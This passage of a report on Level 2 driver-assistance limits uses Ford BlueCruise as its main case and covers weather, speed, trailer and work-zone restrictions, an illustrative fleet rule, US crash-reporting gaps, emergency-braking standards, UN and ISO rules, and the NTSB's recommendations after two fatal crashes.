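| Weather cut-off | Camera, wipers, forecast | The car is already in the fog when the system reacts |
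| Speed cap | Its own speed, sometimes the speed limit | An outdated speed limit allows too high a speed |
| Trailer interlock | Electrical connection at the hitch | The car behaves as if it had no trailer |
| Closure feed | Closures that road agencies publish | The car treats a closed lane as open |

Ford's list of permitted roads is a strong limit because it does not depend on the driver's cooperation, and the NTSB praises it for that reason. But it restricts only hands-free driving, and drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can use BlueCruise on most roads with suitable lane markings.

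The speed cap has a similar gap. Hands-free BlueCruise works up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past that, the software switches to hands-on mode, which works up to 113 mph, a speed the NTSB calls clearly excessive. A fixed cap is otherwise the most dependable limit in the table because it requires only the car's own speed, while a cap tied to the speed limit also depends on the map and the camera.

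Weather limits tend to take effect late. If software averages three seconds of images before it acts, a car at 75 mph travels another 100 m into the fog. A forecast gives earlier notice but covers a wide area, so it can miss fog in one valley or restrict cars on clear roads nearby. A maker could use the forecast to lower the speed cap in advance and the camera to decide when to switch the system off.

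A trailer interlock blocks some or all assistance when the car detects a trailer. Because a trailer without working lights may produce no signal, the car needs a second check. A 750 kg trailer behind an 1,800 kg car reduces acceleration by about 29 per cent for the same driving force. If the car receives no trailer signal but accelerates that slowly on a level road, the software could display a prompt asking the driver whether a trailer is attached. Slow acceleration alone should not settle the question, because passengers and luggage also add weight.

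### Live closure feeds

The Work Zone Data Exchange, started by the US Department of Transportation, is a common format for publishing roadworks data that maps and vehicles can read. An entry can give the location, the start and end times, the state of each lane and any reduced speed limit. It can also show whether someone has verified the location and times or they come only from a plan.

If an agency updates its feed every five minutes and the car downloads it every five minutes, the car's information can be almost ten minutes old, even if the crew reported the closure at once. At 65 mph, a car covers nearly 11 miles in that time. If the published start of the closure is 300 m too far along the road, the car reaches the cones about ten seconds earlier than expected.

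An entry that stays in the work-zone feed after the crew has left causes an unnecessary slowdown. A missing entry is more dangerous if the software then treats the lane as open. The feed should therefore be able to impose a restriction but not lift one. The system should return to normal only when the camera shows or the driver confirms that the works have ended.

The car must also have a function that acts on the feed. In the Philadelphia crash, a live feed could have corrected the map's outdated speed limit, but BlueCruise would not have responded to the new limit unless the driver had switched on Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control.

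### An example fleet rule for fog, a lane closure and a trailer

This rule is an illustration, not a tested standard or any company's policy. It assumes a fleet of 1,800 kg cars, some of which tow unbraked 750 kg trailers.

In fog, the driver notes when a road sign first becomes visible and counts the seconds until the car passes it. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the minimum safe count:

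t = 1.5 + v/(2a).

If the car can brake on a wet road at 5 m/s² alone and about 3.5 m/s² with the trailer, a five-second count is enough at speeds up to 78 mph without the trailer and 55 mph with it.

| | Trigger | Action | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | The count falls below five seconds | Switch driver assistance off and slow down until the count is five again; if that requires less than 40 mph, leave at the next exit | A count of at least eight for ten minutes |
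| Lane closure | The feed shows a closure within two miles, or the driver sees a roadworks sign | Slow to the posted limit and switch driver assistance off before the cones | The driver has passed the end of the works and sees clear lines on both sides |
| Connected trailer | Any trailer is on the hitch, whether or not the car has detected it | Keep driver assistance off, check that the car's trailer mode is on and stay below 55 mph | The driver has unhitched the trailer and checked that trailer mode is off |

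Automatic emergency braking stays on throughout, and driver assistance resumes only when all three conditions allow it. Suppose a driver towing at 55 mph in fog counts four seconds between first seeing a sign and passing it. The sign became visible about 98 m away, so she has to slow to 44 mph to restore a count of five. The feed then reports a closure two miles ahead. If the feed had not included the closure, the first roadworks sign would have triggered the same action. Assistance stays off after she has passed the fog and the roadworks because the trailer is still attached.

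The rule depends on the driver's count, which can also be wrong. If she counted five seconds when the true time was four, she would stay at 55 mph and could hit a stationary car at about 29 mph. A cautious fleet would require a longer count.

### What carmakers, fleet managers and drivers can control

| | Carmaker | Fleet manager | Private driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system works | Sets the limits in software | Can forbid use, but usually cannot change the software | Can leave it off |
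| Speed | Can cap it | Can set a company limit and check vehicle data | Chooses the set speed within the maker's cap |
| Trailers | Designs detection and interlocks | Chooses the trailers and has the wiring checked | Hitches the trailer and checks the settings |
| The journey | Little control | Can delay or reroute it | Can delay it or stop |
| Evidence of failures | Data from every car that transmits it | Its own fleet | Personal experience |

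Carmakers can restrict use most reliably because the limits they build in work even when the driver forgets them. Ford, however, lets drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB argues that it is not an effective safety strategy to expect drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking while judging the risk of speeding. It cites a survey in which 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the maker, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving.

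A fleet manager cannot change the speed above which Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, but can avoid the risk of driving in fog by postponing a delivery until it clears. Waymo used similar control when it tightened its driverless cars' weather limits after the San Antonio flood. A private driver can also postpone a trip, though nobody checks whether they follow their own rule.

### What tight limits cost

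Suppose a driver uses assistance for 10,000 miles a year, with 2 per cent of the distance in work zones and 0.1 per cent in fog. Excluding both conditions would remove only about 210 of those miles. But if each work zone is two miles long, the driver would face 100 handovers a year in work zones alone. The handovers are therefore probably a bigger drawback than losing assistance over those miles.

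The danger of a handover depends largely on how early the driver learns of it. The car can announce a mapped closure a minute ahead but may give only seconds of warning before a fog bank. In some conditions, a maker can avoid a full handover by lowering the speed cap and requiring hands on the wheel. The NTSB describes lowering the speed tolerance in work zones as a way to adapt to a more complex road.

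Losing Level 2 assistance for a few miles may not make driving much less safe. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that the NTSB cites, vehicles with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar vehicles that had only functions such as emergency braking and lane-departure warning. The study covered BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, so newer systems could perform differently. Still, it suggests that drivers would mainly lose convenience if steering assistance switched off in fog, provided that emergency braking stayed on and the handover came early.

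### What makers have to report after a crash

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice from May, puts the number of companies at 106. For driver assistance, a company has to report a crash on a public road within five days of learning about it if both of these conditions apply:

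- The system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end.
- Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

Towing a vehicle away no longer triggers a report by itself unless the car is driverless. The order does not require reports from private drivers or from companies that NHTSA has not named, which would include most fleets using ordinary cars.

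The order is poorly suited to measuring failures in rare conditions. It does not cover near misses, so if a driver brakes just in time after the system fails to detect a lorry in fog, the maker does not have to report it. The form has a field for whether the car was within its operating domain, but NHTSA declined to require more detailed categories. It also declined to collect the distance driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. The agency describes the order as an early-warning tool, not a way to compare systems, and says it can ask for mileage and other details when it investigates.

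In the May notice, NHTSA kept the reporting requirements unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve them for another three years. The previous three-year approval dated from March 2023. Companies do not have to answer a federal information request that lacks this approval. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### Why the crash data are incomplete

A carmaker can report only the crashes it learns about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. Its cars sent the company some driving data, but not whether an airbag had deployed.

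From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes. Ford submitted 35 reports, and nine makers had fewer than ten each. Yet among 2023 models from makers that account for 80 per cent of the US passenger fleet, excluding Tesla, 54 per cent had lane centring. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of the crashes it reported from data its cars sent automatically, but Ford learned of very few of its own that way. The NTSB concludes that the database probably does not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes. Part of the difference between makers comes from how they find out about crashes, so Tesla's large share is weak evidence that its system is more dangerous.

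Even when a crash is reported, the data needed to explain it may be missing. The main BlueCruise module recorded nothing of the San Antonio crash and only the last two seconds before the Philadelphia one. A 2024 US rule requires event recorders to cover the 20 seconds before a crash, up from 5, but does not require data on driver assistance. NHTSA had planned to propose requiring such data but dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems.

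### The US emergency-braking standard

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, will require automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. A car will have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night with low-beam headlights. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes will have to activate, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction.

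Even that weaker requirement could save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car able to stop just in time from 62 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it braked from 74 mph at the same distance. In one study of rear-end crashes, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76 per cent at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39 mph.

The standard would cover a stationary car at night, as in the two BlueCruise crashes. It does much less for the other conditions. Its vehicle tests involve a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead, not a semitrailer across the road, and none take place in rain or fog.

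Makers still have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major makers to September 2031. The agency is still seeking comments on the change, although the headline of its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes it sound final. NHTSA says early tests of 2025 models show that current systems struggle to consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on false braking.

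The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The difficulties NHTSA describes are a reason to give engineers more time, but they also show that drivers cannot yet rely on emergency braking in those conditions.

Most new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 automakers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. Fitting emergency braking is much easier than passing the federal tests.

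### UN Regulation 171 and the ISO standards

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) develops vehicle rules that the EU and many other countries apply, though the United States does not. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the EU's legal database lists as in force, covers the approval of driver-assistance systems. UNECE (2024) treats these systems as Level 2 and describes the rules as minimum safety requirements. Unlike US law, the regulation specifically covers what a Level 2 system does at the boundaries of its operating domain. *UN R171* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes an April proposal to clarify how systems detect those boundaries.

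The rules are also becoming more permissive. In January 2026 a UNECE working party endorsed amendments that would let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers could have their hands off the wheel for this on motorways but not elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs records that Norway welcomed the amendments' stronger driver monitoring but warned that the hands-off provisions could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The working party sent the amendments for a vote in June 2026. UN amendments usually take at least six months to come into force, so even if the vote passed, the new rules would probably not apply before 2027.

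The two ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when the equipment works as designed, such as when a camera cannot detect a lorry in fog. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the known risks and search for unknown ones. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers. It does not set a minimum visibility or a maximum speed.

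ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for describing operating domains, was written for higher levels of automation, but makers of Level 2 systems can use the same categories. A precise description makes a limit easier to test, though a maker can follow the standard and still choose a domain that is too broad. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which puts these reviews in 2027 and 2028.

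### The NTSB's recommendations and the replies

In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations after the BlueCruise investigations.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the systems can do |
| NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify the maker of reportable crashes |
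| NHTSA | Require them to record when the system was available, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances away and recognises attention to a phone in the line of sight |
| Ford | Improve driver monitoring in the same ways |
| Ford | Require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise use, and set speed tolerances that suit the system, traffic and road |

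The recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, not those already on the road. They don't include a ban on hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits, although the NTSB lists that practice as a deficiency. None of the six specifically addresses Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles.

The NTSB cannot force anyone to act on its recommendations. It asked for replies within 90 days, but no formal reply appears to have become public by early December. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA said it would review them and that it had three pending investigations into BlueCruise.

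Ford also stressed that the NTSB had found no defect in how BlueCruise functions, according to CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*. That is a limited defence, because NHTSA, not the NTSB, decides whether a vehicle has a safety defect that requires a recall. A system can also work as its maker intended and still let a driver go 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.
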